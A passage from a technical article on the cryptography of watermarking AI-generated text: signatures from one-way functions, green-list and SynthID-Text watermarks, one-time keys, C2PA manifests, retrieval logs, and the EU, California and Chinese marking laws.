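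The attacker needs no marked text, whereas forging a secret-key watermark requires inferring the key from marked responses. Unlike in the secret-list scheme, a longer key therefore doesn't help, even if the operator uses a gigabyte-long key for a single response and then discards it. Keeping the model's weights secret doesn't help much either, because the function f doesn't involve the model and the attacker can run the marking software on any other model the software supports.

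The argument also doesn't require the watermark to be undetectable. A company would need one-way functions even if it printed a signature in plain view under every answer.

### Rompel's theorem

Rompel's theorem gives the converse, that any one-way function f is enough to build digital signatures. The construction starts from Leslie Lamport's scheme for signing a single message. For each bit of the message, the signer picks two random inputs x₀ and x₁ and publishes f(x₀) and f(x₁). The signer then reveals x₀ to sign a 0 or x₁ to sign a 1. To sign a different message, a forger has to reveal at least one input that the signer kept secret, which means inverting f. But if the signer signs two messages with the same inputs, a forger can combine the revealed ones to sign others.

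To sign many messages, the signer can use each one-time key to sign the public keys of two new ones, and so on down a tree whose leaves each sign one message. But a one-time public key contains two long strings for every bit it can sign, so it is too long for another key of the same kind to sign. The signer has to sign a hash of the new keys, and a forger who found other keys with the same hash could substitute them.

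Moni Naor and Moti Yung showed in 1989 that a fairly weak kind of hash function prevents this. With such a function, an attacker who has to choose the first input before learning which hash function the signer will use cannot then find a second input with the same hash. Naor and Yung built these hash functions from one-way functions in which no two inputs share an output. Rompel showed how to build the hash functions from any one-way function.

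One-way functions are therefore also enough for a publicly checkable watermark, at least in principle. In the scheme above, the software could sign the opening block itself instead of its hash, and it could use a pseudorandom function for the mask and the one-bit hashes, with that function's key included in the public key. These changes would remove the need for a random oracle. The hidden bits would still look random to people without the public key, and a forger would still have to produce a signature on a new opening block.

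Hash-based signatures would require much longer text. The shortest signatures in SLH-DSA, a US standard that relies only on hash functions, are 7,856 bytes, or 62,848 bits. At the experiments' rate of about three tokens per bit, hiding one would take nearly 190,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. BLS signatures are much shorter because they rely on a stronger assumption about elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would break.

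### Signatures that tolerate edits

An ordinary digital signature no longer verifies if anyone changes even a comma in the signed text. Hiding the signature better in the text doesn't solve this. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) puts a signature inside a pseudorandom code, which makes the watermark unforgeable but less robust than the code alone, because the signature is fragile. If a watermark does survive edits, every edited text that still passes the check counts as a forgery by the usual standard for signatures.

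*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* resolves this by changing what a signature certifies. In a robust signature scheme, a signature σ is valid for a text z exactly when

the owner issued σ for some text y that is close to z.

This must hold, except with negligible probability, for every z and σ that an efficient attacker can find, even after the attacker has seen signatures on many texts of its choice. If "close" means "identical", this is the definition of an ordinary signature.

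To build one, the owner makes a summary of y, signs it with an ordinary signature, and gives out the summary and the signature. The summary contains a list of parity checks on y and a short hash of y. Someone checking z computes the same parity checks on it. If z differs from y in only a few places, the differences between the two lists narrow down which bits changed. The checker reverses each possible set of changes and sees whether the result's hash matches the one in the summary. If it does, the checker has recovered y.

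The proof relies on ordinary signatures and a collision-resistant hash function, meaning one where nobody can efficiently find two inputs with the same output. Collision resistance implies that one-way functions exist, but Daniel Simon showed in 1998 that no black-box construction gets it from one-way functions alone. Collision resistance may be unnecessary here, since Naor and Yung's weaker kind of hash function would seem to be enough if the owner chose a new one for each signature after the text was fixed.

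In the watermark, each block of text carries a robust signature of the block before it. A text passes if any block carries a valid signature of the previous one. This proves only that the earlier block is close to something the model wrote, because the signature doesn't cover the later block. Checking a longer chain proves the same for every block except the last.

How much editing the mark survives depends on how the software hides the signature. One version uses pseudorandom codes that withstand adaptive attackers, so it also assumes that a form of LPN is hard. It tolerates changes to a constant fraction of the bits in each block, but detecting the mark requires a secret key. The other version, which anyone can check, hides the signature by discarding blocks until their hashes match. It relies on random oracles and needs the start of each block to be intact. The fraction of changes it tolerates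 shrinks towards zero as blocks get longer, because this method hides very few bits per block, while the summary has to grow with the number of changes it can correct. Both versions handle only substitutions, because an inserted word shifts everything after it and the block no longer counts as close.

### Edits that change the meaning

Suppose a model writes "The vaccine is now recommended for infants" and someone changes "now" to "not". This replaces one token, which changes at most 17 binary digits in an encoding of GPT-4's vocabulary, or about 0.3% of a 5,000-digit block. A watermark that tolerates changes to 1% of the digits will still attribute the text to the model, although the text makes the opposite claim. The attacker hasn't broken the signature or inverted a one-way function. Someone could put a real person's name into a defamatory sentence in the same way, and the company's model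 would appear to have written it.

No hardness assumption can prevent this, because the scheme is doing what its definition of "close" requires. A stricter definition would also reject harmless corrections. Robust signatures offer a partial remedy, because the checker recovers the original text. In the vaccine example, anyone who could run the check would see that the model had written "now". A teacher could compare a student's essay with the model's version and judge how much of the text the student had changed.

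It would be better to sign the meaning, but nobody has a reliable way to compute it. For images, researchers have proposed signing the output of a neural network that is supposed to give similar values only for similar pictures. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* reports that tests of several such networks easily turned up pictures that looked different but had similar values. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, hide a neural network's summary of each picture in the picture, alongside an undetectable watermark. If someone copies the mark onto a different picture, the summary no longer matches and the detector reports a forgery. In tests, it accepted none of the forgeries that copied a mark onto an existing picture. But the detector uses a secret key, and the network must stay secret too, though no hardness assumption protects it.

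Most companies still keep their text detectors private. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) note in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly checkable at once. They suggest marking text with two keys and publishing only one. A forger who uses the public detector as a guide strengthens only the public half of the mark, and the company can usually detect the imbalance with its private key. They don't claim the scheme is unforgeable. If a text passes the public check but the company says it is a forgery, an outsider has to trust the company, as with a private detector.

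## Watermarks that work without a hardness assumption

The watermarks that AI companies use today rely mostly on counting. The software favors some words, and the detector checks whether those words appear more often than chance would explain. The detector's false-alarm and detection rates follow from elementary statistics and would be the same even if P equalled NP. Hardness assumptions matter when the operator also wants to hide the mark from people who study many responses, though an operator with enough random numbers can do this without them.

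### Counting green words

The best-known example is the green-list watermark from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). It seeds a random number generator with a hash of the previous token and uses it to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token and samples as usual. With δ = 2, an even choice between a green token and a red one becomes 88% to 12%. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, adding δ makes little difference, so the model still writes "Obama" after "Barack" even if "Obama" is red.

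The detector needs only the text and the hash function. It rebuilds the list for each position and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, and each green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value. One of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples is a response of 36 tokens with a quarter of the vocabulary green. Unmarked text would contain about 9 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The response contains 28, so z is about 7.3. They put the probability of this happening by chance at about 6 in 10¹⁴, which treats the count as normally distributed. The exact binomial probability is much larger, at about one in 20 billion, but it leaves no practical doubt either.

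A detector that flags texts with z above 4 wrongly flags about three in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this threshold on 200-token watermarked responses from a small open model, with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2. The responses averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected without a watermark, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the responses it missed had low entropy, typically ones in which the model reproduced memorised text.

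The false-alarm rate is calculated as if each token were an independent trial, which isn't true of repeated text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", every "Barack Obama" adds to the score, and a biography written by a person could be flagged as watermarked. Counting each pair of tokens only once solves the problem.

None of this requires the hash function to be hard to invert, or even secret. The lists only have to be unrelated to what innocent people write, so the operator could choose them by tossing coins. For GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, a complete table with one list for each possible previous token takes about 1.3 gigabytes. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a simpler version that uses the same green list at every position. That list is the secret key, and it would fit in 13 kilobytes.

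No assumption could make the green-list watermark undetectable, though. Suppose a question has two one-word answers that the original model is equally likely to give. If a user asks it 200 times, the original model gives each answer about 100 times. If one answer is green and the other red, the watermarked model gives the green one about 176 times. That is more than 10 standard deviations from an even split, so the user can detect the watermark without learning anything about the hash.

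Learning the lists themselves takes more work. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest generating them with a keyed pseudorandom function of the last few tokens. An attacker can then tabulate which tokens follow each context unusually often. The researchers estimate that reconstructing every list takes about V^(1+h) tokens, where V is the vocabulary size and h is the number of earlier tokens the function uses. For a vocabulary of 50,000, this is 2.5 billion tokens with h = 1 and 125 trillion with h = 2.

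They also suggest choosing one of several secret keys at random for each response, with every word green under half of the keys. The bias then averages out over many responses but remains within each one, because the whole response uses one key. A user who asks for 100 coin tosses might get 88 heads in one response and 12 in the next.

### Google's tournament

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids changing the model's probabilities on average. It has several secret keys, one for each round of a tournament between candidate tokens. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, gives the rule. A hash of the round's key, the last few tokens and the candidate itself assigns each candidate a 0 or a 1, called its g-value. With three rounds, the software chooses a token as follows:

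1. It draws 2³ = 8 candidates from the model's probabilities. The same token can appear several times. After "The weather today is", the draw might be grey, overcast, grey, cold, mild, grey, overcast, cold.
2. It pairs the candidates and compares their g-values under the first key. The candidate with a 1 beats the candidate with a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. If "overcast" and "cold" have 1s and the others have 0s, "overcast" beats "grey" in the first pair and "cold" beats "grey" in the second. Coin tosses decide the other two pairs, and "grey" and "cold" might go through.
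3. The four winners meet in pairs under the second key, and the last two meet under the third. The software writes the overall winner.

The effect of one round has a simple formula. If a token has probability p before the round and g-value g, its probability afterwards is

p · (1 + g − ḡ),

where ḡ is the total probability of the tokens whose g-value is 1. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of one half. If only "grey" has a 1, its probability rises to 75%, because it loses only when both candidates are "overcast". If only "overcast" has a 1, the probability of "grey" falls to 25%, and if the g-values are equal it stays at 50%. Over random g-values, these cases average to 50%. The same is true for any starting probabilities, since g and ḡ both average one half. The formula also lets software calculate the result of many rounds without drawing thousands of candidates.

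A detector with the keys averages the g-values over the text. Unmarked text averages 0.5. In the example with two equally likely words, one round raises the average to 0.625. Over 400 such choices, the standard deviation of the average is 0.025, so the gap is five standard deviations after one round, and later rounds add evidence.

The tournament preserves the average probabilities only if each match has two candidates. With three, a word that the model would choose 90% of the time would win a one-round tournament 88.2% of the time on average, but the mark would be stronger. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) distinguishes SynthID-Text's non-distortionary setting, which leaves individual responses unchanged, from a distortionary setting with a stronger signal.

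The non-distortionary setting needs one more rule, because the same few tokens can recur within a response and would produce the same g-values each time. SynthID-Text therefore watermarks only the first token chosen after each context, and samples normally if the context recurs. With this rule and truly random g-values, a single response has exactly the original distribution, averaged over the keys. The proof of this property, called distortion-freeness, uses no hardness assumption. Replacing the random g-values with a hash introduces one, but only in the sense that any test that could detect the change would have to distinguish the hash from random numbers.

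The guarantee doesn't extend to repeated prompts. The operator keeps the same keys, so a word with a 75% chance of being chosen after some context has that same chance in every response where the software marks that choice. A user can notice this by asking the same question many times. Nemecek and colleagues describe the effect as a loss of diversity across responses, which operators can reduce by varying the seed.

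### The live test and the products

Google tested SynthID-Text on nearly 20 million live responses from Gemini, its chatbot. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings didn't differ significantly between marked and unmarked responses, and that raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that ordinary users don't find the marked text worse, but it doesn't show that the watermark is undetectable, because a user rating one answer isn't looking for patterns across hundreds. Google also ran the test itself and reported only aggregate results.

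Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. On prose, the watermark had no more effect than changing the random seed. On code, one model lost at most three percentage points of correctness and the other showed no measurable loss. The detector did little better than chance on code because code allows few choices.

Gemini has carried the SynthID-Text watermark since 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable form, and other companies have followed. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. By early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, although several older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the sampling settings. Only approved organisations can use Anthropic's detector.

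OpenAI announced its own watermark in October. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the watermark would reach ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU within weeks and that developers elsewhere could opt in. The detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 human-written essays, far above the negligible rate in the formal definition of soundness. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December, describes a version of the Gumbel watermark that uses several hidden sets of keys and catches 91–95% of marked text at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

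### What the hash function protects

These products still use keyed functions. SynthID-Text hashes its keys with the context, and Mistral's system uses secret keys for a pseudorandom function. Anthropic has not disclosed how many earlier tokens its version uses or how it manages its keys.

The keyed function prevents an attacker from applying what they learn about one context to others. A user who asks the same question repeatedly can find out which words the mark favours after a particular sequence of four tokens, but there are about 10²⁰ such sequences. If the function is pseudorandom, an efficient attacker who studies some of them learns nothing useful about the rest. A truly random table would give the same protection but would be far too large to store.

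Without one-way functions, an attacker with the model could recover working keys from marked responses and use them to recognise, remove or forge the mark in similar text. The same is true of any reusable secret-key watermark. Text the company had already published would also be exposed, because it was marked with the same keys. The statistical guarantees would largely survive. The detector would flag innocent people no more often than before, and it would still catch unedited responses. Text quality would not change either, because the software would still choose words the same way.

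Outsiders can sometimes detect marks like these without breaking any cryptography, though the results are mixed. In 2026 Desyatirikov found shifts in word choice on several marked Claude models that were consistent with a watermark with shared keys, but the planned test on one of them was inconclusive and another marked model showed no clear shift. Someone who has learned which words a watermark favours in enough contexts can also imitate it by choosing those words.

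### A fresh random key for every response

An operator who wants undetectability without an assumption can go back to the secret list of truly random numbers. Kuditipudi, Thickstun, Hashimoto and Liang developed this idea in *Robust Distortion-Free Watermarks for Language Models*. Their software keeps one long list and starts each response at a random place in it. The detector slides the text along the list looking for a match, allowing for inserted and deleted words. A single response is perfectly distortion-free, but the software reuses the list. If the list has 256 possible starting places, one prompt can produce at most 256 different responses. If a user keeps sending a prompt that should never give the same long answer twice, they would typically see a repeat after about 20 requests.

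If each response uses a fresh list of random numbers, the numbers behind the next response are uniform and independent of everything a user has seen so far, so that response has exactly the original model's distribution. The attacker's advantage in the undetectability game is therefore zero, even with unlimited computing power and queries. The watermark works equally well in all five of Impagliazzo's worlds. The proof that reusable watermarks need one-way functions does not apply to it because its key grows with the text.

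The cost is storage. Each token of GPT-4's vocabulary takes 17 binary digits, and each digit needs its own random number. With 32-bit numbers, this comes to

17 × 32 = 544 bits, or 68 bytes, per token.

A response of 1,000 tokens needs 68 kilobytes of key. A service that generates a billion such responses a day would have to store 68 terabytes of key a day, or about 25 petabytes a year. The text itself, stored as 17-bit token numbers, would take 1/32 of that space. Marking only the first 100 tokens of each response would reduce the key to 6.8 terabytes a day, but anyone could then remove the mark by deleting those tokens.

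### Checking a text against every key

The detector has to test a text against every key because it can't tell in advance which one was used. After a year, the service in the example has 365 billion keys. If each test has a false-alarm rate of one in a million, an unwatermarked text will match about 365,000 keys by chance.

The operator can fix this with a stricter threshold. For an overall false-alarm rate of one in a million, each test may give a false match with a probability of only about 3 in 10¹⁸. In the secret-list scheme, marked text made of T fair-coin digits scores about 1.693T on average. A standard bound shows that unmarked text scores that high with probability at most e^(−0.167T). To keep the overall rate below one in a million, 83 digits are enough for a single key and 243, about three times as many, are enough for 365 billion keys. Computation is the larger burden, since a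 straightforward search would read 25 petabytes of keys for every text checked.

Information theory gives the minimum entropy that this kind of search requires. The formula that He and colleagues derived for missed detections also covers watermarks that carry one of m possible messages, and it assumes no limit on anyone's computing power. It divides the allowed false-alarm rate α among the messages, so α/m replaces α. If α is one in a million, a detector that misses nothing needs at least 20 bits of entropy for a single possible message and about 50 bits for a billion. Testing many stored keys also raises the minimum, because doubling the number of keys halves the false-alarm rate allowed for each.

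In *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints*, Huang, Tian and Narayanan (2026) found a mistake in an earlier construction that was supposed to reach the lowest possible error rate, and gave two constructions that do. Their results hold whether or not one-way functions exist, but the paper models the whole response as a single symbol and doesn't analyze what an observer could learn from a reused key.

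### Observers with limited data, depth or memory

An operator can also reuse a long random key a limited number of times. If a polynomial over a finite field has q random coefficients, its values at any q points are as random as q independent numbers. The Christ–Gunn–Zamir software could condense each seed and position to 128 bits with a random hash, then use such a polynomial in place of its pseudorandom function. Someone who saw at most q marked digits could not detect the watermark unless two inputs coincided, which is very unlikely. Covering 10,000 responses of 1,000 tokens takes 170 million coefficients, or about 2.7 gigabytes of key. The operator could use this key for all its customers, provided that no group of them pooled more than 10,000 responses. However, this method is slow, since computing one value directly takes about 170 million multiplications.

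Other unconditional guarantees limit the observer's computing power instead of the data. One kind applies to shallow circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates. For example, a function can take random bits x₁ to xₙ and output whether each neighbouring pair is equal or different, along with the last bit. Each output bit is easy to compute, but recovering x₁ requires knowing whether the number of 1s in the output is odd or even, with "different" counted as 1. Theorems from the 1980s show that shallow circuits can do hardly better than guessing at this, so the function is one-way against them without any unproven assumption.

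Noam Nisan used the same weakness to build a generator whose output no shallow circuit can tell from random bits. A watermark that took its random numbers from this generator would be hidden from shallow circuits. But these circuits can't even decide whether a long string contains more 1s than 0s, which any phone can do in a fraction of a second, so the guarantee would not protect against a real attacker.

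Limits on memory are somewhat more realistic. Ran Raz proved in 2016 that learning a secret string of n bits from a stream of random parity questions, all answered correctly, requires either at least n²/25 bits of memory or an exponential number of questions. Anyone who can store about n of the questions can solve the problem quickly with linear algebra. The theorem gives an encryption scheme with an n-bit key that is unconditionally secure against attackers with less than n²/25 bits of memory. To withstand an attacker with one terabyte of memory, the key must be about 14 million bits long, or 1.8 megabytes, and encrypting each bit of a message takes millions of steps.

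Ghentiyala and Guruswami's pseudorandom code gives watermarks this kind of guarantee against attackers with limited memory. Ignoring constants, the memory limit is about n^1.5 bits for a codeword of n bits. A 1,000-token response corresponds to a codeword of 17,000 bits, which puts the limit at only 280 kilobytes. Anyone who saves a chatbot's answers to a disk has more memory than that and can also reread each codeword, while the proof assumes that attackers read each one only once.

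## Signed metadata and stored logs

A company can record that its model wrote a text by attaching a signed note to the file, or by keeping a copy of every response and searching the copies later. Neither method changes the model's probabilities or the wording, so neither adds a detectable pattern to the text.

### What a C2PA manifest contains

The leading standard for signed notes comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Camera makers and photo editors use it, and Anthropic attaches such notes to image files that Claude produces. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, calls the note a manifest. Software creates one as follows:

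1. It writes the statements to attach, called assertions. One might record that a generative model created the image, and another might give the date.
2. It hashes the file's contents, skipping the bytes set aside for the manifest, and adds the hash as another assertion.
3. It hashes each assertion and lists these hashes in a short document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with the company's private key, and stores the assertions, the claim and the signature in the file.

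Anyone can check the file by recomputing the hashes and verifying the signature with the company's public key. If a forger changes one pixel, the content hash no longer matches. If the forger also replaces the hash to match, that changes the signed claim, so the signature fails.

The checker must also know who owns the public key. C2PA (2025) handles this with X.509 certificates, which secure websites also use. A certificate authority signs a certificate linking the key to the company, and the checking software keeps a list of authorities it accepts. No hardness assumption protects against an authority that certifies an impostor or a company that signs a false statement.

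Signatures don't need entropy in the text, so a company could sign even predictable output, such as its model reciting the alphabet. But anyone can delete the manifest that holds the signature, leaving a file that looks like any other unsigned file, so a missing manifest doesn't show whether a model wrote the text.

### Attaching a manifest to plain text

PDFs and Word documents can hold a manifest, but when someone copies a paragraph from the file, only the characters go with it. Even if the manifest were copied too, it would be of little use, because its hash covers the whole document and wouldn't match a single paragraph.

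For plain text, version 2.4 of the specification offers a wrapper made of invisible characters. Unicode, the standard list of characters, includes 256 invisible "variation selectors", which normally set the style of the preceding character. Since a byte has 256 possible values, software can write a whole manifest at the end of a text, using one selector for each byte. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes the wrapper as surviving copying and pasting.

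That is true only if the user copies the text all the way to the end and every program along the way keeps the unusual characters. Retyping the text or running a one-line script removes them all. Anthropic doesn't add hidden characters to Claude's answers.

Source code can carry a visible manifest block inside a comment. writerslogic's software library *c2pa-structured-text* can fill this block with a link to a manifest stored elsewhere. C2PA's implementation guidance also describes separate manifest repositories for formats that have no place to embed a manifest. If the text has lost its link, a checker could look up the manifest by the text's hash, but the lookup would fail if even one comma had changed, because the hash would be different.

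### Elliptic curves, RSA and SHA-256

Digital signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do, so every form of signed metadata needs one-way functions. A real manifest also depends on the algorithm used to sign it. *Enum c2pa::SigningAlg*, a documentation page for a C2PA software library, lists the seven algorithms that version 1.0 of the specification allowed. Three use RSA, three use ECDSA, and the last is Ed25519.

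ECDSA and Ed25519 both depend on elliptic curves, where it is easy to add a point to itself k times but apparently hard to recover k from the result. Anyone who can factor the modulus in an RSA public key can forge signatures. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could break all of these schemes.

The manifest also depends on its hash function, usually SHA-256 or a longer hash from the same family. A forger who could make two pictures with the same hash, one harmless and one defamatory, could have a photo editor sign the harmless one and then move the manifest to the other. With SHA-256, finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, and matching a picture that someone else has already signed takes about 2²⁵⁶.

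A broken signature algorithm would cast doubt on old manifests as well as new ones. If someone broke elliptic-curve signatures in 2035, a forger could compute a company's private key from its public key and sign a new picture with a 2026 date. A trusted time-stamp would expose the forgery if the time-stamp's own signature was still secure. C2PA's guidance allows a later program to add a time-stamp to an existing manifest, so an archive could protect its old files by time-stamping them with a stronger algorithm before the old one is broken.

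The most likely replacement is ML-DSA, a US standard whose security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. C2PA stores its signatures in the COSE format, and *ML-DSA for JSON Object Signing and Encryption (JOSE)* (Prorock and Steele, 2026) specifies how to put ML-DSA signatures in that format. C2PA does not appear to have published a timetable for adopting ML-DSA. Makers of PDF software have moved sooner. According to the PDF Association, BFO and Adobe exchanged the first PDF signed with ML-DSA in May 2025, and vendors later agreed to add ML-DSA and the hash-based SLH-DSA to the PDF specification.

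### Signatures made only from hashes

SLH-DSA is the practical signature standard that comes closest to assuming only one-way functions. Its basic component improves on Lamport's one-time scheme, in which the signer reveals one secret for each bit of the message. To sign a digit from 0 to 15, the signer first hashes a secret x 15 times and publishes the result. If the digit is later 6, the signer reveals x hashed six times. The checker hashes this value nine more times and compares the result with the published one.

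Someone who has seen the signature on 6 can't get the signature on 5 without inverting the hash, but can hash once more to get the signature on 7. To prevent this kind of forgery, the signer also signs a checksum that falls whenever any digit rises. An attacker who raises a digit would then have to lower a digit of the checksum, which requires inverting the hash. A 128-bit message takes 32 digits and three checksum digits. With 16 bytes for each digit, the signature is 560 bytes, compared with 2,048 for Lamport's scheme.

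Each of these keys can sign only once, so SLH-DSA puts 512 of them at the leaves of a tree. Every node above the leaves is a hash of the two nodes below it, and the single hash at the top serves as a public key for all 512. The signer proves that a key belongs to the tree by giving the nine neighbouring hashes on the way up. The version with the shortest signatures has seven layers of trees, each certifying the layer below, which gives 2⁶³ leaves at the bottom. Instead of storing them, the signer uses a pseudorandom function to generate the secrets it needs from a short seed.

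Each message goes to a place chosen by a hash. Two messages might land on the same place, so each place holds another kind of hash-based key that can safely sign a few messages. The full signature consists of

7 × 560 + 63 × 16 + 2,912 + 16 = 7,856 bytes,

where the terms are the one-time signatures, the neighbouring hashes, the signature at the bottom, and a random value that goes into the hash of the message.

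SLH-DSA is secure only if its secrets look random and if it is hard to find a second input that matches a hash the signer has already used. It doesn't need full collision resistance. Theorists can build functions with similar properties from any one-way function, but SLH-DSA assumes that a specific hash function, such as SHA-256, has the properties it needs. If that hash function were broken, a new standard could replace it and keep the rest of the design.

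The drawback of SLH-DSA is that it is much slower than ML-DSA and has larger signatures, as Salter and colleagues (2025) note in *ML-DSA in the CMS*. The shortest signatures are 7,856 bytes with SLH-DSA and 2,420 with ML-DSA, while Ed25519's are 64. The size hardly matters for images, since an SLH-DSA signature adds only 0.4% to a two-megabyte picture, but it matters a lot for plain text. A manifest with a signed claim, two certificates and a time-stamp contains at least four signatures, or about 31 kilobytes with SLH-DSA. Encoding them as invisible variation selectors, most of which take up four bytes each, would add about 125 kilobytes to a 1,000-token answer of about 4 kilobytes. A compromise is to use SLH-DSA only for the certificates at the top of the chain, where signing speed doesn't matter, as the developer aidangarske notes in *The First COSE Implementation with ML-DSA*.

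### Searching past answers

Stored logs don't need signatures. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) proposes that providers store every response their models write. To check a text, the provider searches for the most similar stored response and flags the text if the similarity is above a threshold. The search can compare the words themselves or use a neural network that gives similar values to texts with similar meanings.

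Krishna and colleagues built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER to show how weak other detectors were. It cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, which looks for statistical signs of machine writing, from 70.3% to 4.6% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They then stored 15 million responses from one model. Searching these for matches caught between 80% and 97% of paraphrased responses at the same false-alarm rate, depending on the setting.

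Repeated paraphrasing reduced accuracy further. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, reports that five rounds could reduce retrieval's accuracy by 75%. It was unclear whether the paraphrasing had changed the meaning or the search had failed to recognise the same meaning in new words. All these figures describe the models of 2023 and are a poor guide to how well today's models can disguise text. The logs would also be far larger now. A service that generates a billion responses a day passes 15 million in about 22 minutes, and each stored response adds another chance of an accidental match with text the service didn't generate.

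Retrieval needs no hardness assumption. Suppose the model never gives any single response a probability above 2^(−100), and the log holds 365 billion responses. The chance that one of them exactly matches a text that a person wrote independently is at most

365 billion × 2^(−100), or about 3 in 10¹⁹.

This bound holds in all five of Impagliazzo's worlds. Counting near matches raises the bound by an amount that depends on how many texts qualify as near. Entropy still matters because people also write low-entropy sentences that will be in the log, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra", which appears in thousands of schoolbooks.

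The condition on probabilities also fails when a user supplies the text. If a student pastes in an essay and asks the model to correct the commas, the log will contain nearly the whole essay, and a later search will attribute it to the model. Someone could frame a journalist by asking a chatbot to repeat the journalist's article. The Christ–Gunn–Zamir watermark avoids this problem because it leaves copied text unmarked. A provider could catch such cases by storing the prompts too, but that would further reduce users' privacy.

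### Storage, privacy and trust

A log takes less space than the keys for a watermark with one-time keys. The text of a 1,000-token response takes about 4 kilobytes, a seventeenth of the space for its random key. At a billion responses a day, a year's log would fill about 1.5 petabytes, while a year's keys would fill about 25. The log is also easier to search, because an ordinary index can quickly find stored responses that share rare phrases with a text.

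Storing the keys protects users' privacy better than storing a log of the model's answers. Anyone who steals the log can read everything the model told its users, including medical and legal advice. The keys alone reveal nothing about what users asked, and a thief could use them to reproduce an answer only by running the model on exactly the right prompt.

The provider could reduce this risk by storing hashes of every run of eight consecutive words instead of the words themselves. But if the thief could compute the hash function, guessing one run would let them recover the rest word by word. They would already know seven of the eight words in the next run and could try every word in the dictionary for the last. The provider could prevent this by using a pseudorandom function with a secret key stored away from the log. The log would then depend on one-way functions to protect users' privacy,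 though still not to find matches.

Outsiders also have to trust the provider. A company accused in court of generating a text could delete it from the log before searching, or add a text later to claim it. One remedy is to hash each day's responses into a tree, as in SLH-DSA, and publish the hash at the top. For a billion responses, about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each are enough to prove that a particular response was in the tree. If the hash function is collision-resistant, the company can't change the logged responses later and still match the published hash, but outsiders can't tell whether it logged every response.

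A dishonest company might also show different trees to different people. In existing public logs, outside witnesses sign each published hash so that everyone can check they have the same one. TrustFabric, a team that develops such logs, warns that quantum computers could probably forge the witnesses' signatures, and is adding support for ML-DSA.

### What the law requires

The main marking laws in the EU, California and China do not require watermarks to be cryptographically undetectable, and none names a hardness assumption. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

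The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on Article 50 that providers may use one technique or several. The Act's list of examples includes watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin and logs. Source code and very short outputs, both hard to watermark, are exempt. Providers must follow the state of the art, but this doesn't necessarily include experimental research, so a company has no clear duty to adopt pseudorandom codes.

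Most large providers are likely to follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories generally have to use both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. The press standards body IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that meets the Code's terms for metadata.

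For free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, the Code requires only a watermark because, it says, such text "cannot transport metadata". C2PA's invisible characters are a partial exception, but they are easily lost, so the Code's approach is reasonable. Texts shorter than 200 tokens are exempt. Logging is optional and isn't sufficient alone. A provider that keeps a log must restrict it to outputs, give users control over it, and delete entries once they have served their purpose. These rules protect privacy, but without the prompts the provider can't tell whether the model wrote an essay or only proofread it.

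The Code defines a watermark as imperceptible to people, which is much weaker than undetectable. A green-list watermark can satisfy this definition even though a short program can reveal its bias. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. One permitted method is a "signpost" in the content that indicates which company's detector to use. Anyone can read the signpost without a key, so a text that contains one can't be undetectable.

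Signed metadata relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist, although the Code leaves the choice of algorithm open. A company whose text watermark doesn't need that assumption would still need signatures to comply fully, because users must be able to download digitally signed detection results.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, doesn't cover text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that it applies to image, video and audio systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the system and the date, and offer a free detection tool. Large online platforms must start detecting and displaying such data on 1 January 2027, and makers of cameras and recorders have until 2028 to offer similar disclosures.

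China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text. They require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in file metadata that identify the provider. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. A provider may omit the visible label at a user's request, but must then log who received the content and keep the log for at least six months.

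## Is there evidence that one-way functions exist?

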